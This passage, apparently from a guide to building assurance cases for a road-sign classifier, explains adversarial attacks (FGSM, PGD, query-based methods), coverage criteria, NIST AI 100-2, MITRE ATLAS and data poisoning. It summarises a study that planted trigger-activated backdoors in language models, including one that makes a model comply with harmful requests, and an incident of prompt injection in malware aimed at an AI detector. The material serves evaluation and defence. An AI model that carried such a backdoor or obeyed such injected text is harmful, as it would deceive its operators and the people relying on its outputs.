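The draft also covers variation in the training data. In *bootstrap resampling*, the developer draws new training sets from the original at random, with repeats allowed, and retrains the network on each. Similar results suggest that the design does not depend on the quirks of one dataset. This does not help much with goal G3, which concerns poisoned training images. If an attacker has added 300 poisoned pictures to the training set, each resampled set will contain about 300 of them, counting repeats. The retrained classifiers will probably all learn the same backdoor, so their similar results will look like evidence of robustness.

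### Two sentences on attackers

In its two-sentence clause "Measuring adversarial robustness", ISO/IEC proposes measuring the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation. It names the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) and "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis" as ways to produce the perturbation. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal workings and is not normally a method of attack, and the draft cites no source to explain the phrase. ISO/IEC leaves the tester to choose the size of the perturbation, the number of attempts and the attacker's knowledge.

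FGSM and PGD both use the *loss* *J*(*x*, *y*), a number that is large when the network's output for the picture *x* is far from the correct label *y*. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* gives, for each brightness value, the rate at which the loss rises when that value rises. FGSM needs only the signs:

*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*(*x*, *y*))

Every value moves by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. An attacker who wants a specific wrong answer, such as "priority road", can replace *y* with that label and subtract the term instead of adding it.

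If the loss for the two-input network is the negative of the score, the gradient of the loss at (1, 0) is (−2, 0), whose signs are (−1, 0). With ε = 0.6, FGSM takes a single calculation to produce (0.4, 0), the counterexample the solver found earlier.

PGD takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Clip( *x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*J*(*x*ₜ, *y*)) )

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each value within ε of its value in the original picture. PGD starts from a random point near the original, and a tester can repeat it from several such points.

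PGD's smaller steps matter when the loss does not rise steadily. Suppose the classifier misreads a picture only if one brightness value is between 10 and 15 levels below its original, and ε is 20. If the gradient points towards lower brightness, FGSM lowers the value by the full 20 levels and overshoots the failing range. PGD starting near the original with α = 4 would reach total drops of about 4, 8 and 12 levels, and the last of these succeeds.

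### Sampling and searching

Random testing can miss failures that these attacks find easily. For example, a simplified classifier might add up 3,072 brightness values, each multiplied by a weight of +1 or −1, and label the picture "stop sign" if the total is positive. One picture scores 1,000, and the attacker may change each value by two steps.

FGSM moves every value in the direction that lowers the score, so the score falls by 2 × 3,072 = 6,144, far below zero. If the tester moves each value up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 2 × √3,072 ≈ 111. A random change would have to be about nine times its typical size to fool the classifier, which happens less than once in 10¹⁸ tries. Real networks are not simple sums, but the same effect helps explain why tiny adversarial changes can fool a classifier that withstands heavy random noise.

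Now suppose a tester applies 3,000 random perturbations to a picture and sees no failure. The highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence solves

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 0.1%. The tester can fairly report that a random perturbation causes a failure less than about 0.1% of the time.

But a failing region might hold one millionth of all the permitted perturbations. The chance that 3,000 random tries all miss it is (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.7%. If each value can change by up to two steps in either direction, there are more than 10²¹⁴⁷ possible images, so the failing region still contains more than 10²¹⁴⁰. An attacker needs only one of them and searches for it instead of sampling at random.

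The 0.1% rate may be the figure a developer needs for dirt and camera noise, but goal G2 concerns altered signs, so there the developer has to search for failures as an attacker would.

### Attacks by what the tester knows

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) supplies much of the detail missing from the ISO/IEC draft. It covers 20 attack techniques and sorts them first by what the tester knows about the model. A tester with *full knowledge* can see the network's internals, while one with *zero knowledge* can only submit inputs and look at outputs.

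| Tester's knowledge | How the attack searches | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Follows the network's gradient | FGSM, PGD, Carlini/Wagner |
| Full | Stretches the picture or overloads the layers | Spatial transformation, Fast Feature Fool |
| Zero | Attacks a substitute model | Any full-knowledge attack |
| Zero | Estimates the gradient from queries | ZOO, SPSA |
| Zero | Searches using outputs alone | Boundary Attack, Square Attack, rotation and translation |

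A tester without the gradient can estimate it. ZOO, short for Zeroth Order Optimization, raises one input value by a small amount *h*, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the outputs:

slope for value *i* ≈ ( *f*(*x* + *h·eᵢ*) − *f*(*x* − *h·eᵢ*) ) / 2*h*

where *eᵢ* changes only value *i*. For 3,072 values, one full estimate of the gradient takes 6,144 queries, so ZOO works on a few values at a time and uses several shortcuts. The Boundary Attack needs only the final answer. It starts with a change so large that the classifier already errs, then moves back towards the original picture for as long as the error persists.

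ETSI (2024) rates each technique on computing time, number of queries and the quality of its examples, mainly how close they stay to the original picture. FGSM scores high on efficiency in both time and queries but low on quality. The Carlini/Wagner attack is slow but produces examples of very high quality.

How close two inputs are depends on the distance measure. The *L*∞ norm, which the proofs above used for ε, is the largest change to any value. The *L*₂ norm is the straight-line distance, and *L*₀ counts how many values changed. The 25-pixel sticker from the proofs above has a very large *L*∞ distance, but its *L*₀ distance is at most 75 values out of 3,072. An attack limited to small *L*∞ changes cannot produce that sticker, so a test plan that relies on such an attack does not test for it.

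Even the size of a "small" change is a matter of judgement. ETSI describes ε, the size of the change in FGSM, as small enough to go undetected, and reports that the method's inventors chose 0.25 for one simple classifier. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about 64 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image, and most people would notice it.

Some attacks have so few parameters that a tester can try every combination on a grid. Rotation and translation have three, an angle and two shifts, so a grid of 61 angles, seven horizontal shifts and seven vertical shifts contains only 2,989 versions of each picture. These changes also resemble what a vandal can do by twisting a sign on its pole. FGSM and PGD assume an attacker who can set each brightness value in the digital picture, but the attacker in the road-sign example can change only the sign itself. FGSM and PGD tests can therefore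 overstate that attacker's abilities by allowing changes nobody could paint, and understate them by leaving out large stickers.

ETSI also discusses *transferability*, the tendency of an adversarial example for one model to fool others, even models with a different architecture or training set. Transferability makes it worthwhile to keep a database of examples for later tests. However, ETSI notes that a developer could design a system to recognise the test examples and behave differently on them. A developer can cause the same problem less deliberately by training the classifier on the database and then testing it on the same examples.

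Every test also needs a way to decide whether an answer is right, which testers call an *oracle*. In *differential testing*, the tester compares two systems that do the same job and investigates when they disagree. ETSI warns that the reference system may have errors of its own. If both systems learned from the same wrong labels, they can give the same wrong answer, and the test will miss the error.

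TR 104 066 covers testing of the component only, though ETSI says that its integration with the rest of the system needs testing too. In the car, a detector has to find the sign before the classifier reads it, and the software may combine readings from many video frames. An attack that works on one still picture could fail in the car for either reason. A sticker could also stop the detector from finding the sign at all, which a test of the classifier would not show.

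### Coverage criteria

How does a tester know when to stop? Programmers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. ETSI describes similar *coverage criteria* for neural networks, which count neurons in place of lines of code:

- Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold during the tests.
- *k*-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into *k* equal sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach.
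- Neuron boundary coverage counts how often the tests push neurons above or below that range, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only the cases above it.
- Top-*k* coverage is the share of neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one test input.
- Surprise adequacy measures how much the pattern of neuron outputs for a test input differs from the patterns for the training data.

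(ETSI's formula for neuron coverage counts a neuron only if it exceeds the threshold for *every* test input. Taken literally, extra tests could then lower coverage but never raise it. The intended condition is almost certainly "at least one".)

The two-input network has two neurons, *h₁* and *h₂*, and the single picture (1, 0) activates both. One test therefore achieves 100% neuron coverage, although the attacker can still fool the network with ε = 0.6.

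Coverage has little connection with robustness in larger networks either. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared coverage with two robustness measures on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. The measures were the CLEVER score, which estimates the distance to a change of answer, like the separability metrics above, and the Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply the network's output can change. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation between coverage and robustness, also weak, was between strong neuron activation coverage and the CLEVER score on the photographs. Most of the coverage criteria correlated with each other, so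 a tester who reports several may be reporting much the same thing several times.

These results are limited because the CLEVER score is itself an estimate. Still, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of the field, also reports that the correlation is weak.

Newer coverage criteria are also disputed. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined Neural Coverage, a prominent criterion from 2023. They found that it breaks two basic rules: adding a test should never reduce coverage, and the order of the tests should not matter. They also questioned how its inventors ranked test sets when evaluating it.

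The amount of computation is a further obstacle for large models. According to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), the computation for one criterion grows with the square of the number of neurons, so a network with a million neurons would require on the order of 10¹² operations for each pair of test inputs.

ETSI cites the 2019 result and advises against relying on coverage alone. To decide when to stop testing, it prefers direct measures of robustness, such as the CLEVER score, with a target the tester sets beforehand. In an assurance case, a coverage figure can support the claim that the tests exercised many parts of the network, but it should not be used as direct evidence for G2.

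### Successful and failed attacks

ETSI defines a passed test as one in which "no vulnerability has been detected", which does not mean that none exists. If PGD finds one picture within ε = 2 of the original that the classifier misclassifies, that disproves the claim that the classifier is stable around the original. If PGD finds nothing, the tester knows only that this attack failed with these settings, and a stronger attack may still succeed.

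Suppose the developer of the two-input network replaces its score with the score's sign, so that the network outputs 1 for every positive score and −1 otherwise. All its decisions stay the same. But the output is now flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and FGSM adds ε · sign(0) = 0 to the input. The test at ε = 0.6 finds no failures, although the network still misclassifies the point (0.4, 0). The Boundary Attack would find this weakness because it does not use the gradient. A tester who noticed the sign step and attacked the score directly would also find it.

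An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence. The Carlini/Wagner attack began as one, in an attempt to show that a defence called defensive distillation did not work. ETSI notes that the attack always succeeds because it has no upper limit on the size of the change. The useful result is therefore the size of the smallest change it finds. If a verifier proves stability up to ε = 2 for a picture and the attack finds a failure at 5, the true limit lies between 2 and 5.

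The problem has persisted beyond image classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke most of the recent language-model defences they tested by adapting their attacks, although the original evaluations had mostly reported very low attack success rates.

Attacks and proofs can be combined to bound robust accuracy on a whole test set. In the illustration above, the verifier's results put robust accuracy between 71% and 91%. If the developer then runs PGD on the 2,000 undecided pictures and it fools the classifier on 1,300 of them, the upper bound falls to 78%. Only more proofs can raise the lower bound. A developer who ran PGD alone would have reported 78%, the most optimistic figure compatible with the evidence.

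The PGD log supports a claim of this form:

- Goal: PGD finds no misread version, within 2 brightness steps, of 7,800 of the 10,000 pictures in list L.
- Context: The exact classifier file, and the step size, number of steps and number of random starts.
- Context: The tester has full access to the network and its defences.
- Solution: The log of the attack, with every successful example.

To get from this goal to G2, the developer must also claim that no realistic attacker would do much better. An obvious defeater is that nobody tried an attack designed for this classifier. The developer can answer it only with a record of a serious attempt, which should include who made the attempt, how long they spent and what they knew about the defence.

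## A survey of known attacks: NIST AI 100-2

A team can try hard to break its classifier and still overlook a whole type of attack. The testers of the sign classifier might spend months on stickers without asking whether someone had tampered with the ready-made network they started from. A list of known attacks, such as NIST's taxonomy AI 100-2, makes this less likely. Vassilev and colleagues compiled the taxonomy from a large literature review, conversations with experts and their own research.

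### How the taxonomy works

The taxonomy has one part for *predictive* AI systems, such as the sign classifier, which output a label or a number, and one for *generative* AI systems, such as chatbots, which produce text, images or other content. Within each part, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

Someone attacking predictive AI can have three goals. An *availability breakdown* keeps other people from using the system, for example by making it too inaccurate to rely on. An *integrity violation* makes the system give wrong answers that suit the attacker, such as identifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A *privacy compromise* reveals information about the training data or the model. Attacks on generative AI can have a fourth goal, *misuse enablement*, in which a user gets around limits the owner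 has set, such as a chatbot's refusal to help with a crime.

There are six capabilities for attacks on predictive AI. The right-hand column applies them to the road-sign example.

| Capability | Meaning | Does the road-sign attacker have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change some of the training examples | Yes, through outside suppliers |
| Testing data control | Change the inputs the model receives in use | Yes, by altering signs |
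| Query access | Submit inputs and see the outputs | Yes, by buying the car and watching the dashboard |
| Label limit | No control over the labels of the poisoned examples | Depends on who labels the pictures |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Not in the car |
| Source code control | Change the training code or a library it uses | Not in the car |

Unlike the other items on the list, label limit restricts the attacker. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add *resource control*, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model reads while in use.

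The last two rows show a gap in the example, because assumption A1 covers only the software in the car. An attacker could tamper with a pretrained network on a public website, or with a library the developer uses for training, and the car would then run a poisoned model even if no one had tampered with the car itself. The developer needs either a wider assumption or a new goal about its suppliers.

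Knowledge has three levels:

- A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture and the training settings. Adaptive attacks belong here when the attacker also knows the defences.
- A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to query it.
- A *gray-box* attacker is somewhere in between, and may for example know the architecture but not the parameters.

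The white-box attacker in NIST AI 100-2 is slightly stronger than ETSI's attacker with "full knowledge" of the network's internals, because it also has the training data. For example, an attacker who notices that hardly any training pictures show signs in snow can target snowy conditions.

With these terms, context C2 could describe an attacker who wants the classifier to misread particular signs, can alter signs by the road, can add up to 300 training pictures without choosing their labels, can query the classifier through the dashboard, and knows its architecture but not its parameters. A reviewer can dispute each part of that description separately, which would be much harder if C2 specified only "a realistic attacker".

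A citation of AI 100-2 should also give the edition. NIST (2019) published a draft forerunner, which a draft of AI 100-2 replaced in March 2023. The first final edition is numbered AI 100-2e2023 but came out in January 2024. In it, Vassilev and colleagues sorted attacks by the stage of learning and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and covered generative models. The March 2025 edition keeps this scheme, adds authors from the British and American government AI institutes, and covers work from 2024, such as benchmarks for attacks on AI agents.

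### Evasion and the defences that have lasted

Besides FGSM, PGD and the Carlini/Wagner attack, the white-box class contains two variants that matter for road signs. A *universal* perturbation is a single pattern that fools the classifier on most pictures, so an attacker could design one sticker and print it many times. A *physically realisable* attack works on real objects. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, and others who fooled an object detector, which is harder because a detector processes many boxes of different sizes in each picture.

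In the black-box class, *score-based* attacks use the model's confidence scores, and *decision-based* attacks use only its final answer. The car's buyer sees only the final answer, on the dashboard. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who holds a new printed sign in front of the camera every minute could make 1,000 queries in about 17 hours. An attack with printed signs would probably need more queries, since most of these methods change the digital image directly.

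Many proposed defences have failed against stronger attacks. In one study cited in the taxonomy, researchers bypassed 10 methods of detecting adversarial examples, and in another they broke 13 defences with adaptive attacks.

Detection seems easier than correct classification, because the system would only have to notice that something is wrong. The computer scientist Florian Tramèr showed that the two are equivalent, at least if computing time doesn't matter. Suppose a classifier has a detector that never raises an alarm on a clean picture. For any picture within distance ε of a clean one, the classifier either gives the right answer or the detector raises an alarm. Now let an attacker move a clean picture by at most ε/2, and call the result *x′*. The defender can proceed as follows:

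- Search all pictures within ε/2 of *x′* for one that raises no alarm. The search must succeed, because the clean original is among them.
- Use the classifier's answer for the picture found. That picture is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the answer is right.

The defender now has a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2 without having to flag any inputs. A developer who claims to have a strong detector is therefore claiming to have nearly solved the original problem, and a reviewer should ask for evidence strong enough to support that claim.

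Vassilev and colleagues name three classes of defence that have held up. One is formal verification, with the limits of scale and computation described above. Another is *adversarial training*, in which the developer attacks the model during training and adds the adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Stronger attacks give a more resilient model, but the repeated attacks take a lot of computation and the model usually becomes less accurate on ordinary pictures.

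The third is *randomised smoothing*. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and gives the answer that wins the most votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer gets a share *p* of the votes, where *p* is more than half, the answer cannot change for any alteration with an *L*₂ distance below

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 64 brightness steps and *p* = 90%, *R* is 64 × 1.28 ≈ 82 steps. (In practice the tester estimates *p* from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit.) A sticker that changes 75 brightness values by 200 steps each is at a distance of 200 × √75 ≈ 1,732, far outside the guarantee. Even the two-step neighbourhood from the formal proofs does not fit inside it, because its corners are 2 × √3072 ≈ 111 steps away. Smoothing works on large networks that verifiers can't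 handle, but a developer would still need other evidence about stickers.

Smoothing also reduces accuracy, and Vassilev and colleagues treat the conflict between accuracy and robustness as inherent. They recommend comparing models on both at once. Suppose model A reads 98% of ordinary signs correctly and 40% of attacked ones, B reads 94% and 70%, and C reads 93% and 65%. C is worse than B on both measures, so the developer can drop it. The comparison doesn't settle the choice between A and B, because each is better on one measure. Robustness can also conflict with fairness and explainability, so a developer who chooses B may have to justify more than the loss of four percentage points in ordinary accuracy.

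### Four ways to poison a model

*Availability poisoning* makes the model worse on all inputs. The simplest method is label flipping, where the attacker adds examples with wrong labels. Ordinary accuracy tests normally reveal the damage. To prevent it, a developer can clean the data before training, for instance by leaving out any example that lowers accuracy when added. The developer can also train several models and let them vote, or use a training method that ignores the examples with the largest errors.

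*Targeted poisoning* changes the answer on a few chosen inputs, such as the stop sign at one junction, so it hardly affects the results of accuracy tests. In the *clean-label* version, the attacker cannot set the labels and has to choose or alter the pictures so that the model learns the wrong lesson from correctly labelled examples. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging" to defend against and cite an impossibility proof for defending against attacks on a whole subgroup of inputs. They suggest access controls, checks on the data, and records of where it came from. Another option is differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can influence the model but may make the model less accurate.

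*Backdoor poisoning* needs control of both training and testing data, because the attacker has to plant the trigger and later show it to the model. The first published attack, BadNets in 2017, used a small patch like the yellow square in the road-sign example. Later triggers include sunglasses, earrings, natural-looking reflections, and patterns spread over the entire picture. The taxonomy covers several kinds of defence:

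- *Data sanitisation* looks for training examples that the network represents differently from the rest. It works less well when the attacker adds only a few.
- *Trigger reconstruction* searches for a pattern that reliably switches the model's answer, and generally assumes that the pattern is fixed.
- *Model inspection* looks for signs of a backdoor in the finished network. One method trains a second classifier to recognise poisoned models, which requires thousands of example models.
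- *Certified defences* give a guarantee against a limited amount of poison.

The last of these can produce evidence of the kind G3 needs. Suppose the developer splits the training set into 500 separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets them vote. On one picture, 400 models vote "stop sign" and 60 vote for the runner-up. Each poisoned picture the attacker adds goes into one part, so it can change at most one vote and reduce the lead of 340 by at most two. The attacker must therefore add at least 170 pictures to change the result. But if the training set has 100,000 pictures, each model learns from only 200 and will be less accurate.

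The guarantee also applies only to the picture the models voted on. The developer doesn't know the trigger, so has no picture of a stop sign with a yellow square to check. BagFlip, another certified defence in the taxonomy, also adds noise to the pictures at the time of use, so its guarantee can extend to small triggers.

NIST AI 100-2 cites a theoretical result that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. The road-sign example makes this plausible. If every stop sign with a yellow square is labelled "speed limit", a defender cannot tell from the pictures alone whether an attacker added the square or some country really marks its speed limits that way, and would need to know about road signs.

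*Model poisoning* changes the model directly. It is a particular problem in *federated learning*, where many devices train a shared model and send their updates to a server. The server can reject updates that look abnormal, but a determined attacker can craft updates that pass the filter. A supplier can also deliver a poisoned model or poisoned training code, and Vassilev and colleagues call robustness against such suppliers "a critical open problem". They cite a theoretical construction of undetectable backdoors, though nobody knows whether it is practical.

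NIST AI 100-2 also cites a language model that seemed harmless but became harmful when the user converted its weights to less precise numbers. The sign classifier goes through a similar conversion before it runs on the car's chip, which is another reason to test it in its final form.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Much of the poisoning literature expresses the attacker's strength as a percentage of the training data. According to the taxonomy, label flipping may require a large percentage of poisoned examples, and one intrusion detector relies on less than 2% of the data being malicious. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world because the attacker has to control part of the training process, but they warn that someone with little money could control a fraction of a public dataset.

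If a poisoning attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned, a developer can weaken the attack by adding clean data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is true of language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

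They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (pieces of words) of training text per parameter, so larger models saw more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

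Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. An attack counted as successful if *perplexity*, which is high when text is unpredictable, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the rise was above 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this made no visible difference to the result. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of its training data. An earlier study had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1%, which for the same model would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the size used here.

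Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They resumed the training of an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on how much clean text lay between them. They also poisoned the later training stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that the model would comply if the request included the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

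The experiment does not show that 250 web pages can put a backdoor in a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors inserted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it. They tested only simple behaviours, and a more complicated one might need more examples. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to larger models is extrapolation.

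The number 250 also does not carry over to a classifier of road signs, which is a different kind of model with far less training data. But the developer should follow the experiment in measuring the attack by the number of poisoned pictures, not by their share of the training set. A threat model for G3 that limits the attacker to 0.1% of the training set allows 100 poisoned pictures in a set of 100,000 and 1,000 in a set of a million, so the permitted attack grows whenever the developer buys more data. A limit in pictures avoids this, and the developer can tie it to something checkable, such as the number of pictures any one supplier delivers. The limit for the certified defence above is also measured in pictures.

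### Can a case claim to cover every attack?

A natural use of the taxonomy is as a checklist. Its index contains 15 codes for attacks on predictive AI, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning, so two organisations can be sure that they mean the same thing. For the sign classifier, the check might look like this:

| Attack classes | Place in the assurance case |
|---|---|
| Evasion, black-box evasion | G2 |
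| Data, targeted, backdoor and clean-label poisoning | G3 |
| Model poisoning | No goal yet; A1 covers only the car |
| Energy-latency attacks, which make a model slow or power-hungry | No goal yet; G1 is about correct answers and ignores late ones |
| Model extraction, the theft of a model through queries | No goal yet; a stolen copy makes evasion easier |
| Reconstruction, membership inference and property inference, which reveal training data | Outside G1; record the reason |

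The list has helped the developer find three omissions in ten minutes. The developer might then be tempted to write the goal "The case considers all attack classes" and cite the taxonomy as its solution.

That goal has several defeaters. Vassilev and colleagues state that the taxonomy is not an exhaustive survey, and count more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. They leave ordinary cyberattacks on the surrounding software to other taxonomies. New attacks have appeared since the report was published in March 2025. The index also omits two codes (NISTAML.016 and .017) that the text uses for attacks on the availability of generative AI. In June 2025, NIST noted on the report's web page that there was an error on page x, where the index begins. Cisco, which employs two of the authors, presented the update as meeting a need for a "comprehensive" picture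 of threats, but a reviewer should rely on the report's statement that it is not exhaustive.

A more modest goal avoids these objections: "The case addresses every predictive-AI attack class in NIST AI 100-2e2025, or gives a reason for leaving it out." A developer can also approach completeness by listing the system's entry points. An attacker can influence the classifier's answer only through the training data and labels, the training code, the model file, the software that runs it, or the picture from the camera. The list also covers unpublished attacks, since they must use one of these entry points too. It is only as good as the developer's knowledge of the system, but a reviewer can check that knowledge against the design documents. The developer can then test the list against the taxonomy, because each known attack should fit one of the entry points.

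NIST AI 100-2 lists attacks without estimating how likely they are. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, but they give no frequencies and don't score the effort each attack takes. They also don't recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application, so the developer has to work out, for example, how bad a misread stop sign would be. The taxonomy doesn't specify a test procedure, such as a number of attempts or a maximum change. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results from different papers are routinely impossible to compare because researchers use different assumptions and methods.

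The list of defences has the same limit. The statement "The developer used adversarial training, which NIST lists as a mitigation" can explain a strategy in a justification, but it is not evidence for G2.

### From attack classes to controls

NIST has begun to connect the attack classes with SP 800-53, its main catalogue of security measures. It contains hundreds of *controls*, such as restricting access or keeping logs. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an *overlay* as a selection of controls adapted to a particular use, with extra guidance.

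NIST (2026) published an annotated outline for predictive AI in January. Each entry would give a control, the life-cycle phases in which it applies, its assumptions, guidance for AI systems, and the codes of the relevant attacks from AI 100-2. Candidate controls include provenance, input validation, integrity checks and penetration testing. For G3, a provenance control would require the developer to record where training pictures came from.

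This would fill one gap in the taxonomy by giving the developer something to do about each attack and an auditor something to check. It would not show that the measure works, since a developer could keep perfect records of pictures that a dishonest supplier had poisoned before delivery. It would also supply few numbers, since only one of the 11 controls in the outline's summary table, vulnerability scanning, is marked as having recommended parameter values.

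The outline fits the sign classifier imperfectly for two reasons. It is written for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI for purposes such as predictive maintenance and screening job applicants, and NIST plans a separate volume for developers. It also assumes a moderate-impact system and the corresponding controls. Under the federal rules behind these impact levels, a possible loss of life makes a system high-impact, and misreading a stop sign could well meet that criterion.

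The overlays are also late. NIST planned public drafts by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 June, and final versions in 2027. On 20 October 2026 the January outline was still the newest overlay text on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. (An executive order of September 2026 made federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which changed the project's name but not the documents already published.)

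A companion project has produced a more general document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, a preliminary draft of December 2025. It builds on NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that an organisation should achieve. The draft covers what NIST describes as securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Only the first area concerns attacks on the sign classifier. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft suggests considerations for each outcome. It could therefore support a claim about how the developer organises its security work, but that claim would be additional to G2 and G3 and could not replace the evidence either of them needs. The comment period has closed,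 and the project's renamed page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

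## Records of attacks on real systems: MITRE ATLAS

The developer of the sign classifier can use NIST's taxonomy to list the kinds of attack that researchers know about. A sceptical reviewer may still ask whether anyone has tried one outside a laboratory. MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, has records that help answer that question.

### How ATLAS is organised

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. ATLAS has four main kinds of entry:

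- A *tactic* is something the attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as Reconnaissance, which means gathering information about the target.
- A *technique* is a way of achieving it, such as acquiring public AI artifacts. Some techniques have sub-techniques, in this case for datasets and for models.
- A *mitigation* is a countermeasure, linked to the techniques it is meant to hinder.
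- A *case study* retells one attack as a sequence of steps, most of them labelled with a tactic and a technique.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, contains 16 tactics, 14 of which have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers any way of reaching the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a substitute model or poisoning the target.

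| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 |

The first two rows come from release notes, MITRE (2021) and MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The May 2026 figures come from *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the training company CyberDefenders, except for the count of mitigations. That count comes from EC-Council, a certification body whose other totals match those in the guide. Case studies in the July release are numbered from zero to at least 66, so it has at least ten more than the May total.

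An assurance case should cite the release number, 2026.07, rather than the date in the file's header. The July file's header still gives 27 May 2026 as the date of the last change, although the newest entries are from 31 July.

### Feasible, demonstrated, realized

In September 2025, MITRE began to label each technique with its *maturity*, meaning the level of evidence behind its use:

- *Feasible*: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
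- *Demonstrated*: it has been effective in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- *Realized*: a real attacker has used it in a real incident.

The first two definitions require that the technique worked, but the third requires only that somebody used it, so "Realized" is not simply a stronger version of "Demonstrated". A sub-technique can also have a different label from its parent, so an author should cite the label of the exact entry. For example, MITRE labels the acquisition of public AI artifacts "Realized" but the sub-technique for datasets only "Demonstrated".

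ATLAS also labels each case study as an *exercise* or an *incident*. Of the 39 case studies MITRE added between April 2025 and July 2026 (numbers 27 to 65), 28 are exercises and 11 are incidents.

The labels "incident" and "exercise" also don't reliably show whether an attack worked or affected real people. One incident is a piece of malware containing a *prompt injection*, text meant to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The malware's author apparently hoped that an AI-based detector would read the text and report no malware, but it did not work on the models that Check Point's researchers tried. Another incident is malicious code in an Amazon programming tool, but a syntax error kept the code from running. In one exercise, a researcher published a harmless but booby-trapped add-on for ClawdBot, an AI assistant that people run on their own devices, and 16 users ran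 it within eight hours.

### Who writes the case studies

People outside MITRE can propose case studies, techniques and mitigations for ATLAS. According to Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*, a copy of the documentation for MITRE's data, the ATLAS website compares an uploaded case study with a template. This check can catch a missing date but can't detect a false one, and the documentation describes no procedure for confirming that the events took place.

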